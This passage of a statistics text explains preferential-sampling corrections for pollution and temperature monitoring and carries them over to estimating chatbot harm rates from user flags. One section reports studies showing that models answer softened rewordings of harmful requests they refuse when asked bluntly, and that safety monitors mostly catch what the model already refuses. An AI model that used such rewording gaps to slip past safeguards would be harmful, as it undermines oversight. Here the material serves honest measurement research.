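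The estimates of the average level are more troubling. MCEM's estimate of the typical lead concentration is more than 50% higher than the Monte Carlo estimate from the same 63 samples. Its mean log concentration of 1.985 is higher than three quarters of the readings. That is possible if the survey strongly favoured clean places, but there would have to be a lot of lead where nobody sampled. da Silva and Contreras Montenegro regard the higher figure as the corrected one, and MCEM estimated β better in their simulations, but they gave it the true value of φ, which no analyst of real data would know.

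The 2000 survey provides a check on all three methods, because β should be close to zero for a near-regular grid. MCEM and the Monte Carlo method gave estimates within two standard errors of zero. The Laplace estimate was 2.75 standard errors below zero, so an analyst who didn't know the design could have concluded that the grid was preferential. This may be partly due to the gaps in the grid, or to two extreme readings that Diggle and colleagues had replaced but da Silva and Contreras Montenegro kept.

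### Black smoke in Britain

Galicia had two surveys, but Britain's records of black smoke, a measure of fine particles in the air, cover decades. Over that time, officials opened and closed monitoring sites as pollution fell. An analyst can therefore track how the selection of sites changed and compare the earlier readings of sites that closed with those of sites that stayed open.

Zidek, Shaddick and Taylor (2014), in *Reducing Estimation Bias in Adaptively Changing Monitoring Networks with Preferential Site Selection*, followed 624 smoke monitoring sites that were running in 1970. By 1996 only 193 remained. The sites that closed tended to record less smoke than those that stayed, and the few sites that officials added elsewhere recorded more. The average of the remaining sites therefore understated how much the air had improved.

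Their correction uses inverse weighting, a method from survey statistics, instead of a shared latent field. For each year, they used a site's earlier readings to estimate the probability that it would stay open. Multiplying these yearly probabilities gives the site's chance of staying open from 1970 to the year in question, which determines its weight.

The correction cut the estimated average for 1996 from 9.8 to 1.1 micrograms per cubic metre. In the early years, it had a smaller effect on the estimated number of sites above the European guide value of 34. For 1974, for example, the estimate fell from 211 of the 624 sites to 189.

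The 1996 figure of 1.1 is probably too low. Zidek and colleagues report geometric means, which average the logarithms of the readings. If 193 of the 624 sites had a geometric mean of 9.8 and all 624 had one of 1.1, the 431 closed sites must have had a geometric mean of about 0.4, making the surviving sites about 24 times as polluted as the closed ones. When Zidek and colleagues extended each closed site's trend with a straight line, they got 2.4 for the whole group. They consider that method simplistic, and it overestimated the average in their simulations, but the gap shows how much the estimate depends on the method. One likely cause of any overcorrection is that multiplying probabilities over 26 years gives a few clean surviving sites very large weights.

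### The same monitors, two populations

Watson, Zidek and Shaddick (2018), in *A General Theory for Preferential Sampling in Environmental Networks*, returned to black smoke with a model closer to the one for Galicia. They used 1,466 sites that operated at some point between 1966 and 1996. Their model predicts the smoke at each site and, for each year, whether the site is open. Two preference parameters link these predictions. One measures whether officials favoured smoky regions, and the other whether they favoured spots smokier than their surroundings. After the first year, selection depends on the smoke estimated for the year before, since officials could not know the coming year's level.

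The effect of the correction depended on which places Watson and colleagues counted as candidates for a monitor. They first considered only the 1,466 places that had a monitor at some time. The regional preference was clearly positive, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.99, but the correction hardly changed the estimated pollution. Sites averaged 12 consecutive years of readings, so even the uncorrected model could estimate a site's missing years from its other readings. Their simulations suggest that the correction would matter more if sites were short-lived and pollution rose and fell irregularly.

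They then added thousands of places that never had a monitor, about 5 km apart across Great Britain. The regional preference rose to 2.77, and the estimated average for Great Britain fell to about a quarter of its previous value. Most of the fall came from areas with few or no monitors, such as northern Scotland, mid-Wales and the tip of Cornwall. The uncorrected model had given the Scottish Highlands roughly the average pollution of the monitored places, although the region has almost no industry. The corrected estimate is more plausible, but there are no readings from the Highlands to check it against. The 95% intervals there were wide enough to include the uncorrected estimates.

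Officials had set up the network to track human exposure, so Watson and colleagues also weighted the map by population. The correction lowered the estimated share of people living above the guide value in 1966 from 89% to 73%. This change was much smaller than the change in the national average over land area, because most people lived near monitors.

Watson and colleagues included an extra spatial field to account for reasons for placing monitors that were unrelated to smoke, such as local politics. The data could not determine the distance over which this field varied, and the 95% interval ran from very short distances to very long ones. This did little harm because the field turned out to be weak. In simulations of a similar but smaller dataset, they again had difficulty estimating this distance but recovered both preference parameters accurately.

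The preference parameters are hard to interpret, even though their intervals are narrow. The interval for the regional preference in the second analysis was 2.76 to 2.79, but that range assumes the model is right. Watson and colleagues note that population density and industry would probably explain much of the preference if the model included them. They also assumed that preference was equally strong every year, although their uncorrected estimates suggest that open sites were cleaner than closed ones until about 1980 and dirtier after officials closed almost half the network in 1982.

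### Heat measured from back gardens

The Galician and British studies could not compare their corrected maps with separate measurements from the same time. Kim and colleagues could do so for four cities in their temperature maps of North Carolina. Volunteers there had driven, cycled or walked planned routes with heat sensors, in a campaign run by NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. Kim and colleagues correlated their predictions for each neighbourhood with the campaign's temperature maps at three times of day.

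They tested their two-stage model and a joint model, which keeps the single shared field. They compared each with an uncorrected model of the same type. The table gives the average correlations across the cities.

| Time of day | Joint model: uncorrected | Joint model: corrected | Two-stage model: uncorrected | Two-stage model: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
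| Afternoon | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Evening | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The joint correction greatly improved the afternoon predictions, which Kim and colleagues emphasise, but it made the morning and evening predictions worse and brought no overall gain across the three times. The two-stage correction changed little at any time.

The averages also hide large differences between cities. In Durham, the joint correction raised the evening correlation across census tracts from 0.09 to 0.49. In Charlotte, it lowered the evening correlation from 0.75 to 0.20 and the morning correlation from 0.65 to −0.23, so the corrected morning map tended to show hotter tracts as cooler. This may be because the joint model uses one preference parameter for the whole state. In a separate analysis, Kim and colleagues found that the link between neighbourhood income and the number of stations varied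 strongly from county to county.

They argue that the corrected model behaves much like the uncorrected one when station density has little to do with temperature, and that the two are only weakly related in the morning. The joint model's morning results do not fit that account, because the correction lowered the correlation from 0.44 to 0.27. The correction may have continued to have an effect because the prior distribution for the preference parameter was centred on −0.5, so the model started from the assumption that hotter neighbourhoods have fewer stations.

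The check has two limits. NOAA's maps are themselves predictions, which a machine-learning model made from the volunteers' readings and data such as tree cover. Kim and colleagues warn that the usual tests of those maps may overstate their accuracy. Correlation also doesn't measure whether predictions are too high or too low overall, because adding a degree to every prediction leaves it unchanged. In Durham, the joint correction raised the estimated average evening temperature from 27.07°C to 27.86°C. The correlations show that it improved the predicted pattern of hot and cool neighbourhoods there, but not whether the extra 0.79°C was right.

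### Extreme pollution in California

Regulators often care more about the worst days than about the average, and they may place monitors accordingly. *A Bayesian hierarchical model for preferentially sampled spatial extremes data* (Brusco and Berrocal, 2026) analyses the highest daily concentration of fine particles (PM2.5) that each of 192 Californian monitors recorded each year from 2017 to 2024. A normal distribution fits these maxima badly because a few are far higher than the rest. All those above 200 micrograms per cubic metre occurred during nearby wildfires or prescribed burns.

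Brusco and Berrocal therefore modeled the maxima with a distribution that has a long upper tail and a median that shifts with the latent field. The same field affects the probability that a place has a monitor, which they modeled using da Silva and Gamerman's method of discarded candidate sites. Because the monitoring network changes slowly, only the part of the field that stays the same from year to year affects where monitors are. Separate yearly fields account for events such as a bad fire season.

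In simulations of preferentially sampled data, a model that ignored the preference gave biased estimates. In California, accounting for the preference significantly changed which areas appeared to exceed a pollution threshold over three years. Both California models were fitted to data from the same monitors, so comparing them shows that the conclusion depends on the assumption about how monitor sites were chosen, but not which map is more accurate.

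The analysis also relies on information from Brusco and Berrocal's prior distributions. They used a tight prior for the distance over which the field's correlation fades, because such data often cannot determine both that distance and the field's variance. They also chose a prior under which the expected number of candidate sites was twice the number of actual monitors, partly to help the calculation converge.

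### Where the missing information came from

In Galicia, the extra information came from the 2000 grid survey, which made β easier to estimate, provided that lead levels varied by similar amounts and over similar distances in 1997 and 2000. The survey could not confirm the corrected map for 1997, because pollution had changed in between.

For places that once had a monitor, the British corrections used earlier readings, which showed what kinds of sites had closed. For places that never had one, Watson and colleagues had to assume that a monitor could have stood there and that officials' preference for smoky regions extended to them. These assumptions about why measurements were missing, rather than the measurements themselves, led to the largest change in estimated pollution.

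The North Carolina model used population counts to estimate how many stations to expect in each neighbourhood, and its prior indicated the likely direction of the preference. The model was fitted without the volunteers' measurements, so they could be used to detect its failure in Charlotte. The Californian study had priors and a long record from the same monitors, but that record is not enough to determine how polluted the unmonitored places were.

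Zidek and colleagues expect their method to work best when a network keeps some sites that represent the places it no longer covers. If there are no such sites, and researchers don't have good knowledge of how officials chose the others, they see no alternative to adding monitors, perhaps temporary ones.

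## When the strength of preference can be learned from the data

The corrections for moss, smoke and heat relied on assumptions and outside data that a larger preferential sample could not always have replaced. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if an unlimited amount of the same kind of data would determine it uniquely. *Learning Models from Data with Measurement Error* (Adams, Ji and colleagues, 2019) defines a model as identifiable if different settings of its parameters always produce different distributions of data. Because this is a property of the model and not of any dataset, an analyst can check it with algebra before collecting data.

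### Two numbers for three unknowns

The chatbot with a million conversations had 200 confirmed harmful flags and 4,995 flags on harmless conversations. Write f₁ for the probability that users flag a harmful conversation and f₀ for the probability that they flag a harmless one. Dividing the counts by a million gives two equations:

p × f₁ = 0.0002

(1 − p) × f₀ = 0.004995

The share of unflagged conversations adds no third equation, because it is whatever remains. With three unknowns and two equations, one can choose almost any harm rate and solve for the rest:

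f₁ = 0.0002 / p

f₀ = 0.004995 / (1 − p)

The only restriction is that a probability can't exceed 1. For f₁ this requires p to be at least 0.02%, and for f₀ it requires p to be at most 99.5%. Every harm rate in between fits the flags exactly.

| Harm rate p | Harmful conversations flagged (f₁) | Harmless conversations flagged (f₀) | Flag ratio κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 100% | 0.50% | 200 |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.50% | 40 |
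| 1% | 2% | 0.50% | 4 |
| 3.85% | 0.52% | 0.52% | 1 |
| 50% | 0.04% | 1.0% | 0.04 |
| 99.5% | 0.02% | 100% | 0.0002 |

A harm rate of 0.02% would mean that users flagged every harmful conversation, and a rate of 99.5% would mean that every unflagged conversation is harmful. The second is absurd, but we can't rule it out from the flags alone. Collecting a hundred times as many conversations would make the estimates of 0.0002 and 0.004995 more precise but leave the range of possible harm rates almost unchanged.

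### Bounds and what narrows them

Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, used the same arithmetic early in the pandemic, when authorities had tested about 0.5% of the population of Illinois and 1.7% of New York's. They wrote the infection rate as the sum of one part for people who had tested positive and another for everyone else. If the rate among untested people could be anything from 0 to 1, the interval for the whole population is at least as wide as the untested share, which was 99.5 percentage points in Illinois. This is a worst-case bound, a method that goes back to Manski's 1989 work on missing outcomes. The chatbot's interval is also a worst-case bound, and its width of 99.48 points equals the share of conversations that nobody flagged.

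Manski and Molinari narrowed their interval by assuming that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. This was credible because people usually needed symptoms or contact with a case to get a test. The equivalent assumption for flags is that κ is at least 1, which lowers the upper bound from 99.5% to 3.85%. This assumption is less credible for AI because users sometimes like harmful answers.

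If the assumption does hold, it also narrows f₀ to between 0.50% and 0.52%. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is then about f₁, the share of harmful conversations that users flag. An analyst can therefore express the missing assumption as a range for either κ or f₁. A κ of 10 to 100 gives the harm rates of 0.4% to 0.04% found earlier, and an f₁ of 5% to 50% gives the same rates because f₀ is close to 0.5% throughout.

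Trying several values of κ is a sensitivity analysis. Manski and Molinari object to the usual practice of reporting separate estimates under several strong assumptions, because often none of them is realistic. They prefer to start with a weak assumption that most people would accept, then report the whole interval it implies. For the flags, that means justifying a range for κ before calculating, instead of choosing a few round numbers and treating the middle one as the answer.

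*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) does this for infections. Its selectivity factor, also written κ, is a ratio of odds instead of probabilities. It divides the odds that an infected person gets a test by the same odds for an uninfected person. In the chatbot example, the probability ratio of 40 corresponds to an odds ratio of 49.75. Using 40 in Stoye's formula would give a harm rate of 0.12% instead of the correct 0.1%.

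Stoye also shows how an assumption about test errors can determine the answer. Manski and Molinari assumed that between 10% and 40% of negative results were wrong, and their interval for the infection rate in Illinois on 6 April 2020 ran from 0.1% to 51.7%. Under that assumption, no data could have brought the upper bound below 40%. Stoye instead assumed that tests detect between 70% and 95% of infections, which doesn't directly limit how common infection is.

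Reviewer errors matter for the same reason. If 1% of the 4,995 flagged conversations that reviewers cleared were harmful, there would be about 250 harmful flags instead of 200. With κ still at 40, the estimated harm rate would rise by about a quarter.

### Other ways to get a third equation

Adams and colleagues studied mothers' under-reporting of smoking during pregnancy. They assumed that nonsmokers never claim to smoke, much as reviewers who make no mistakes never confirm a flag on a harmless output. They proved that any one of three further assumptions identifies the rate of under-reporting. The simplest is that the rate is already known.

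The strength of preference can also be learned from two reports that are independent given the truth, such as a mother's own answer about smoking and a laboratory test. Among the mothers the test identifies as smokers, the share who also reported smoking estimates the reporting rate. If an automated monitor found 100 harmful conversations and users had flagged 20 of them, f₁ would be 20% and the harm rate 0.1%. But if the monitor and users both tend to catch the most blatant harms, the estimate of f₁ is too high and the estimated harm rate too low.

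The remaining option needs only one set of reports but assumes a particular curve, such as the logistic, for how the probability of smoking varies with characteristics like age. A logistic curve runs from 0 to 1, so if the share of mothers who report smoking levels off at 80% in the groups most likely to smoke, the model attributes the missing 20% to under-reporting.

Learning the strength of preference from the data works badly for rare harms. At the low end, a logistic curve is almost exponential, so halving it looks nearly the same as shifting it sideways. Suppose the riskiest conversations have a harm rate of 1% and users flag half of the harmful ones. Confirmed harmful flags would then make up 0.5% of those conversations. A shifted curve with complete flagging would predict 0.5025%. Distinguishing the two at two standard errors would take about 160,000 confirmed harmful flags from that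 group alone.

Changes in the amount of testing are another source of information. Benatia, Godefroy and Lewis (2024), in *Estimating population infection rates from non-random testing data*, measured how the share of positive tests in US states changed as more people got tested, then extrapolated to untested people. They estimated 12 infections for every identified case. This was in line with antibody surveys, which provided a check on the extrapolation that testing data alone could not.

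### Where the spatial model gets its missing equation

A city's air monitors also provide too few equations to separate the true mean from the strength of preference. Their readings centre on μ + βσ², so an average of 5 fits either a city with a true mean of 4 and βσ² = 1 or a city with a true mean of 5 and no preference. The shape of the distribution doesn't help, because preference shifts it without changing its variance. Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa (2026), in *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random*, likewise give an example of two Gaussian models with identical observed data, one with completely random gaps and one with gaps that depend on unseen values. They restore identification by restricting how the probability of observation behaves.

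In the shared latent process model, the missing equation comes from pairs of monitors. Each monitor raises the expected value of the field at distance u by βσ²ρ(u; φ), which at the monitor's own site is the bias of βσ². Nobody can measure this bias directly, because there are no readings from places without monitors. But an analyst can see how much higher the readings are where a second monitor stands nearby. The two averages are

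- μ + βσ² over all monitors
- μ + βσ² + βσ²ρ(u; φ) over monitors with another monitor at distance u.

Suppose the readings average 5 over all monitors and 6 over monitors that have another one next door, close enough that ρ is almost 1. Then βσ² is about 1 and the city's mean is about 4. If the monitors with a close neighbour also averaged 5, there would be no sign of preference. Lu and colleagues use this comparison in their fast correction, estimating the extra pollution at various distances between monitors and extrapolating to a distance of zero.

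The second monitor serves the same purpose as the laboratory test for smoking and needs similar conditions. It must respond to nearly the same pollution as the first, so the field must be correlated over distances at least as long as the gaps between monitors. If pollution varied independently from one street to the next, neighboring monitors would provide no information about β. The second monitor must also be independent of the first given the field, which the Poisson assumption ensures.

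The remaining information comes from assuming that the field is Gaussian and that its link to the intensity is log-linear. Under these assumptions, expected pollution rises by the same amount from a random place to a monitored place as it does from a monitored place to one with a second monitor next door. Only the second increase can be estimated directly from the data, so the first has to be inferred from the model.

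This equality fails under a different link. In da Silva and Gamerman's version, the chance that a candidate site gets a monitor is Φ(βS/σ), which levels off in very dirty places. With β and σ both set to 1, monitored places average 0.56 above the city's mean, and those with a second monitor next door average 0.85 above it. The visible difference between these two averages is 0.28, half the hidden difference between monitored places and the city's mean. An analyst who assumed the log-linear link and compared neighbours would remove only half the bias.

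Groups of three monitors could reveal this mistake, because a third monitor adds only 0.18 under da Silva and Gamerman's link. But the correction depends on how monitored places differ from places with no monitor, and these groups could not show that.

Within the log-linear model, the data contain information about preference. Hsiao (2025), in *Statistical approaches for understanding and addressing preferential sampling in model-based geostatistics*, recounts a proof by Pati, Reich and Dunson that the observed sites and readings yield a proper probability distribution for the preference parameter, even when the analyst starts from an improper prior, which is too vague to be a probability distribution. They also proved that estimates approach the true value as the region grows.

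A parameter that is identified in principle can still be hard to estimate. Diggle and colleagues needed Galicia's second survey to judge the precision of β. In one of Lu and colleagues' simulations, where the true intercept was 1 and the field's correlation faded slowly, the correction moved the average estimate from 1.19 to 1.09. But it also raised the standard deviation across runs from 0.28 to 0.41, so the typical error, which combines bias and variation, rose from 0.34 to 0.42. When the correlation faded twice as fast, the correction lowered the typical error from 0.42 to 0.27.

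### Why a good fit is not enough

Comparing how well models fit the data may not show which assumption is right. In the table of harm rates, for example, all six rows fit perfectly. The same problem arises more generally with missing data. Little (1993), in *Pattern-Mixture Models for Multivariate Incomplete Data*, called models that describe each pattern of missing data separately "chronically underidentified", because no data exist on the missing values within a pattern. Such models need restrictions or prior information.

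Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, extended the point to fitted models in general. Their argument splits any fitted model into three parts:

- how often each pattern of gaps occurs
- how the observed values are distributed within each pattern
- how the missing values are distributed, given the observed values and the pattern.

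Only the first two parts affect the fit to the observed data, so an analyst can replace the third and change the predictions for all unseen values without changing the fit. Molenberghs and colleagues replace it with what the model implies about the unseen values when the pattern of missingness is ignored, and they describe the result as missing at random.

That description needs correcting because, as Morikawa and colleagues explain, a 2014 result by Kano shows that the rebuilt model is missing at random only under a special condition. In the chatbot example, if we start from the model with a harm rate of 0.1% and give unflagged conversations that same rate, the overall rate becomes 0.12% and κ is about 33, so flagging still depends on harm. The model that is missing at random has κ = 1 and a harm rate of 3.85%. All three models fit the flags equally well, so the correction does not weaken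 the warning about fit.

Equal fit also limits what a significance test can prove. Molenberghs and colleagues stress that a test of missing at random against an alternative is valid only if the alternative model is correct. In Galicia, the likelihood ratio statistic of 27.7 compared β = 0 with other values of β within the shared model. It is evidence that lead levels and sampling sites were related, but much weaker evidence for the log-linear link, which determined how much the correction changed the predicted lead levels in places without samples.

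However, some assumptions about missing data can be tested. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) gives an example with two yes-or-no variables, either of which may be missing. One missing-at-random model for them has seven parameters, while the observed data provide eight free numbers, so the data can contradict the model. The chatbot example allows no such test because it has fewer numbers than unknowns. If air monitor sites are independent of pollution, readings near other monitors should be no higher than elsewhere, which can be tested. Passing such a test does not rule out a difference that affects only unseen values.

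### When ignoring preference does little harm

Preferential sampling barely affects estimates of slopes and the variogram, so identifying the strength of preference matters less when those are the quantities of interest. This does not hold for the intercept. The proofs by Lu and colleagues require Gaussian fields, sites that follow a Poisson process given the field, and a region that keeps growing, with correlations that fade fast enough for distant parts to be nearly independent.

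Having separate fields for the sites and the readings mattered when the method was applied to trees in a Panamanian rainforest, where each tree was a site and its diameter was the reading. Trees in dense areas were thinner, and the two kinds of correlation faded over quite different distances. Software for the shared model failed on these data, probably because it assumes that the two fields are proportional.

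Hsiao examined what happens when monitors become denser within a region of fixed size. He showed that the standard likelihood method can then learn the same features of the field's correlation whether or not the placement of monitors is preferential, provided that every place has some chance of getting a monitor. If officials never monitor places below a certain pollution level, this condition fails, and adding monitors elsewhere does not fix it.

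His simulations used β = 1 and σ² = 1.5, so the plain average of the readings was 1.5 too high. The table shows how much the standard method, which ignores preference, overestimated the mean μ in three of his nine types of field. The last two columns give the root mean square error, which also includes variation from one simulation to the next.

| Field | Bias, 100 sites | Bias, 3,200 sites | Error, 100 sites | Error, 3,200 sites |
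|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough, short-range correlation | 1.40 | 0.80 | 1.41 | 0.80 |
| Intermediate | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Smooth, long-range correlation | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The bias shrinks because the method accounts for correlation between readings. Twenty monitors crowded into one polluted neighbourhood provide much of the same information, so the method gives them much less total weight than twenty scattered ones. A less computationally demanding method that used the readings only in pairs improved little as sites were added. The intercept bias that Lu and colleagues describe, by contrast, comes from ordinary least squares, which weights every reading equally, and it persists however large the region becomes.

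In the smooth field, the bias almost vanished but the total error hardly fell, because μ is the mean of the random process that generated the field, and a single region is only one draw from that process. The region's own average, however, is the closer counterpart of a harm rate, and it becomes easier to estimate as sites are added. In the intermediate field, the typical error of the map fell from 0.79 with 100 sites to 0.22 with 3,200, and the error in a map's average can't exceed the root mean square error of that map. In the rough field, the map's error was still 1.25, about the standard deviation of the field itself, so 3,200 sites were far too few.

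### The same data with opposite rankings

Lu and colleagues and Hsiao show what still holds under preferential sampling when particular conditions are met. Shirota (2026) shows in *Unidentified prediction-risk rankings under spatial sampling with fixed inclusion probabilities* that without such conditions, even an analyst who knows a great deal may be unable to tell whether a correction will help. He constructed two situations with the same distribution of the field, the same observed data and the same probability of selection at every site, but a correction improves predictions in one and worsens them in the other.

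In a simplified version, four places are each dirty or clean with equal probability, independently of one another, and officials monitor two of them. If an odd number of places 1, 2 and 3 are dirty, officials choose the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} with probability 1/4 each, {1, 3} and {2, 4} with probability 1/12 each, and {1, 4} and {2, 3} with probability 1/6 each. If an even number of those three are dirty, they swap the 1/4 and the 1/12.

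Each place has a one-half chance of being monitored, whatever the pollution. Two monitors cannot cover all of places 1, 2 and 3, so an analyst never knows whether an odd number of those three are dirty. Over many repetitions, each pair of places is monitored one sixth of the time, and its readings look like two independent coin tosses.

Suppose the monitors are at places 1 and 2 and both find dirty air. Place 3 is then dirty with probability 75%, because that would make the number of dirty places odd, and officials favour this pair when the number is odd. If they followed the opposite rule, favouring 1 and 2 when the number is even, the probability would be 25%. The data would look the same under both rules. Correcting for the original rule works better than ignoring selection if officials follow that rule, and worse if they follow the opposite one.

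Shirota proves this for continuous Gaussian fields, with or without measurement error. Ignoring selection produces the same avoidable squared error, A, under both rules. The corrected predictor has no avoidable error under the rule it assumes and 4A under the opposite rule. If the two rules are equally likely, any method of choosing between the predictors from the data will be right half the time, however many times the experiment is repeated.

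The theorem shows that such cases exist, but Shirota does not claim that the gap is large in practice. The selection rule is artificial because it depends on pollution at places the officials do not monitor, and it differs from the Poisson process of the shared model. The result therefore does not show that existing corrections fail, and it does not conflict with Lu and colleagues' theorems, which concern different quantities under stronger assumptions. Shirota notes that restricting the selection rule, or using validation data from outside the sample, may settle which predictor is better.

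The ambiguity also affects predictions for individual places, not the overall average. In Shirota's design, every place has the same chance of selection regardless of its pollution, so the uncorrected mean of the two readings is an unbiased estimate of the mean of all four places. A random audit sample can supply the equation that user flags lack because it has the same property.

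## Carrying the spatial model over to conversations, assumption by assumption

Developers can collect users' flags with almost no effort, while a random audit takes up reviewers' time, so it would be valuable if the spatial model could estimate a harm rate from flags alone. No published study appears to have fitted the shared latent process model to AI outputs. Applying it to conversations means building an analogy and then checking whether each assumption still holds.

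### From a map to a chatbot's traffic

The analogy starts with an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the numbers can serve as map coordinates.

| On the map | In a chatbot's traffic |
|---|---|
| A place, x | A conversation's position in the embedding space |
| Area | Number of conversations |
| Pollution, S | The chatbot's tendency to produce harm at that position |
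| Monitor sites, X | Examined conversations |
| Readings, Y | Reviewers' verdicts, harmful or harmless |
| The city's average | The harm rate, p |

A harm rate is an average over conversations, not over the embedding space, most of which is empty. The expected number of examined conversations near x is therefore the number of all conversations near x multiplied by exp(α + βS(x)). Kim and colleagues used population the same way for home weather stations.

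The verdicts are yes or no, while pollution readings can take any value. *Preferential sampling for presence/absence data and for fusion of presence/absence data* (2018) deals with this by recording a "yes" wherever a latent Gaussian process is above zero. For conversations, the verdict would be "harmful" when μ + S(x) + Z is above zero, where Z is the part of the outcome that position does not explain. If S is normal across the traffic, the harm rates are

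p = Φ(μ / √(σ² + τ²)) over all conversations

Φ((μ + βσ²) / √(σ² + τ²)) over examined conversations

When harms are rare, a modest error about the strength of preference produces a large error in the estimated harm rate. Suppose σ² + τ² is 1 and μ is −3.09, which gives a harm rate of 0.1%. If βσ² is 1, the rate among examined conversations is 1.8%. An analyst who starts from that 1.8% but believes βσ² is 0.5 will estimate a harm rate of 0.48%, nearly five times the true rate.

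The analyst also has to decide which text to embed. If the embedding includes the chatbot's answer, the position largely determines whether the answer is judged harmful, and the spatial model becomes a harm classifier trained on flagged examples. If it includes only the user's prompt, S describes how likely the chatbot is to go wrong on that prompt. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) defines this as the probability that any one answer a model generates to a given prompt is a failure. This is the closer counterpart of pollution at a place, so from here on a position means a prompt.

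Morandi and Viswanathan come closest to the spatial model. They embedded 5,000 prompts, reduced the coordinates from 768 to 5, and used an algorithm to group the prompts into 18 dense clusters. For each cluster, their best model estimates the share of good answers and how often users rate good and bad ones. This is a joint model of selection and quality, but it has no spatial field. It treats adjacent clusters as no more alike than distant ones, so it can't estimate the strength of preference by comparing neighbours.

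They supplied that information instead by assuming, in a prior, that bad answers typically draw about 2.5 times as much feedback as good ones. Their estimates of the share of good answers were then off by 4 to 13 percentage points, while models without such a prior were off by 22 to 33 points in the main test. The prior was close to the truth in that test, where the simulated ratio was typically about 3. An error of 4 points may be tolerable when 62% of answers are good, but it is 40 times a harm rate of 0.1%.

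### Is the whole domain known?

The spatial correction requires an analyst to know where a monitor could have stood. A developer with complete logs knows the equivalent for conversations, because the logs include the unflagged ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes daily measurement of this kind, using probability samples from a platform's record of what it showed its users. A developer can also go back and read an unflagged conversation, whereas nobody can now measure the air over the Scottish Highlands in 1966.

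But a log can include conversations that nobody could flag. Suppose half of the million conversations in the running example take place in other companies' apps, which have no thumbs-down button, and harm is equally common in both halves. Users then flag 100 harmful conversations instead of 200. An analyst who knows that users flag 20% of harmful conversations where there is a button, but not that half the traffic has no button, will estimate a harm rate of 0.05%, half the true rate. The shared model would make a similar error, because it would treat missing flags as evidence that conversations were harmless. Removing the traffic without a button from the domain, as Kim and colleagues removed areas of water, fixes this, but the estimate then covers only the traffic with a button.

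Leaving out too many unflagged conversations causes the opposite error. If flags concentrate on harmful topics and the analyst drops the topics with few flags, the remaining conversations are more harmful than average and the estimate is too high. The choice of which candidate places to include also had a large effect in the British smoke study.

Outsiders usually have no list of conversations. A journalist may have a folder of screenshots, and an academic may have a set of test prompts. *How catastrophic is your LLM?* argues that prompts written by experts cannot cover all possible outcomes, and that many evaluations test isolated prompts although harm often emerges over a conversation. An outsider can embed such prompts but doesn't know how much real traffic lies near each one, and so can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low. A more elaborate model can't supply this missing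 count, whose absence is also the main obstacle with incident reports. A public collection of conversations could stand in for the traffic, but the estimated harm rate would then be for that collection's users.

### Do similar prompts carry similar risks?

Pollution spreads through the air, so a reading on one street helps predict the level on the next. Prompts have no such physical connection, but Broadwater and Broadwater found that failures still cluster among prompts with similar meanings. They gave two small open models 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a collection organised by type of risk. Each model answered every prompt 5 times and later 150 times. Qwen 2.5 7B had no failures on 4,923 prompts in the first round, but it failed at least once on 16% of those in the second.

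They then tested whether a prompt's neighbours could predict these hidden failures. They ranked each prompt by how many of its 20 nearest neighbours had failed in the first round. The top tenth of the ranking contained 2.3 times as many hidden failures as a random tenth for Qwen, and 1.8 times as many for Gemma 3n E4B. Near-copies do not explain the result, because prompts with the same intent were not counted as each other's neighbours. However, the relationship is weak. Even with their best method for Qwen, the top tenth contained only a quarter of the hidden failures.

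Small changes in wording can also matter more than the subject. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) put 647 harmful requests to Gemma-4-31B in three degrees of bluntness. The model answered 52.6% of them in the most indirect wording but only 1.9% in the bluntest. It refused 344 requests in the bluntest wording but answered them in a softer one. Two automated graders judged these answers against the original requests, and for 86% of these requests both rated at least one answer harmful.

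Refusals of harmless prompts are just as uneven. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built about 10,000 prompts by rewording 2,000 originals without changing their meaning, and found that models refused some prompts while accepting close paraphrases. A benchmark that uses one wording per request misses this variation. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) points out that repeating the same wording does not reveal it either, because repetition measures only the randomness of the model and the judge.

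That randomness is considerable. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, testing each prompt under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got different verdicts across runs. Instability was much greater in some regions than in others. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of copyright requests were unstable by Larsen's measure, but none of the self-harm requests were.

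The best defence of the spatial model is that it already allows for such roughness. The error term Z, which Diggle and colleagues also use for fine-scale variation, can include both random differences between answers and differences in wording. Unstable yes-or-no verdicts are also to be expected wherever the chance of harm is not close to zero or one.

This defence fails if wording also affects which conversations get examined. If the harm rate is 52.6% for indirect requests and 1.9% for blunt ones, and each makes up half the traffic, the overall harm rate is 27%. But if an automated monitor flags 50% of blunt requests and 5% of indirect ones, only 6.5% of the flagged conversations are harmful. Because both wordings have almost the same position, a single smooth field cannot represent this difference in flagging rates. If the monitor also flags harmful topics more often, β will be positive,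 and the correction will lower an estimate that is already too low. Users who react to harmful answers could push the error the other way.

Recording bluntness and adding it to the model would fix the problem in this example, just as adding a road map helps when modeling traffic pollution, but it would not help with differences in wording that nobody has thought to record.

An embedding space also has many more dimensions than a map. Dividing each coordinate into 10 intervals gives 100 cells on a map but 100,000 in the five dimensions that Morandi and Viswanathan used. Their clustering algorithm classified 49% of the prompts as too isolated to belong to any cluster, and they left those prompts out. If harmful requests tend to be unusual, dropping isolated prompts makes the estimated harm rate too low.

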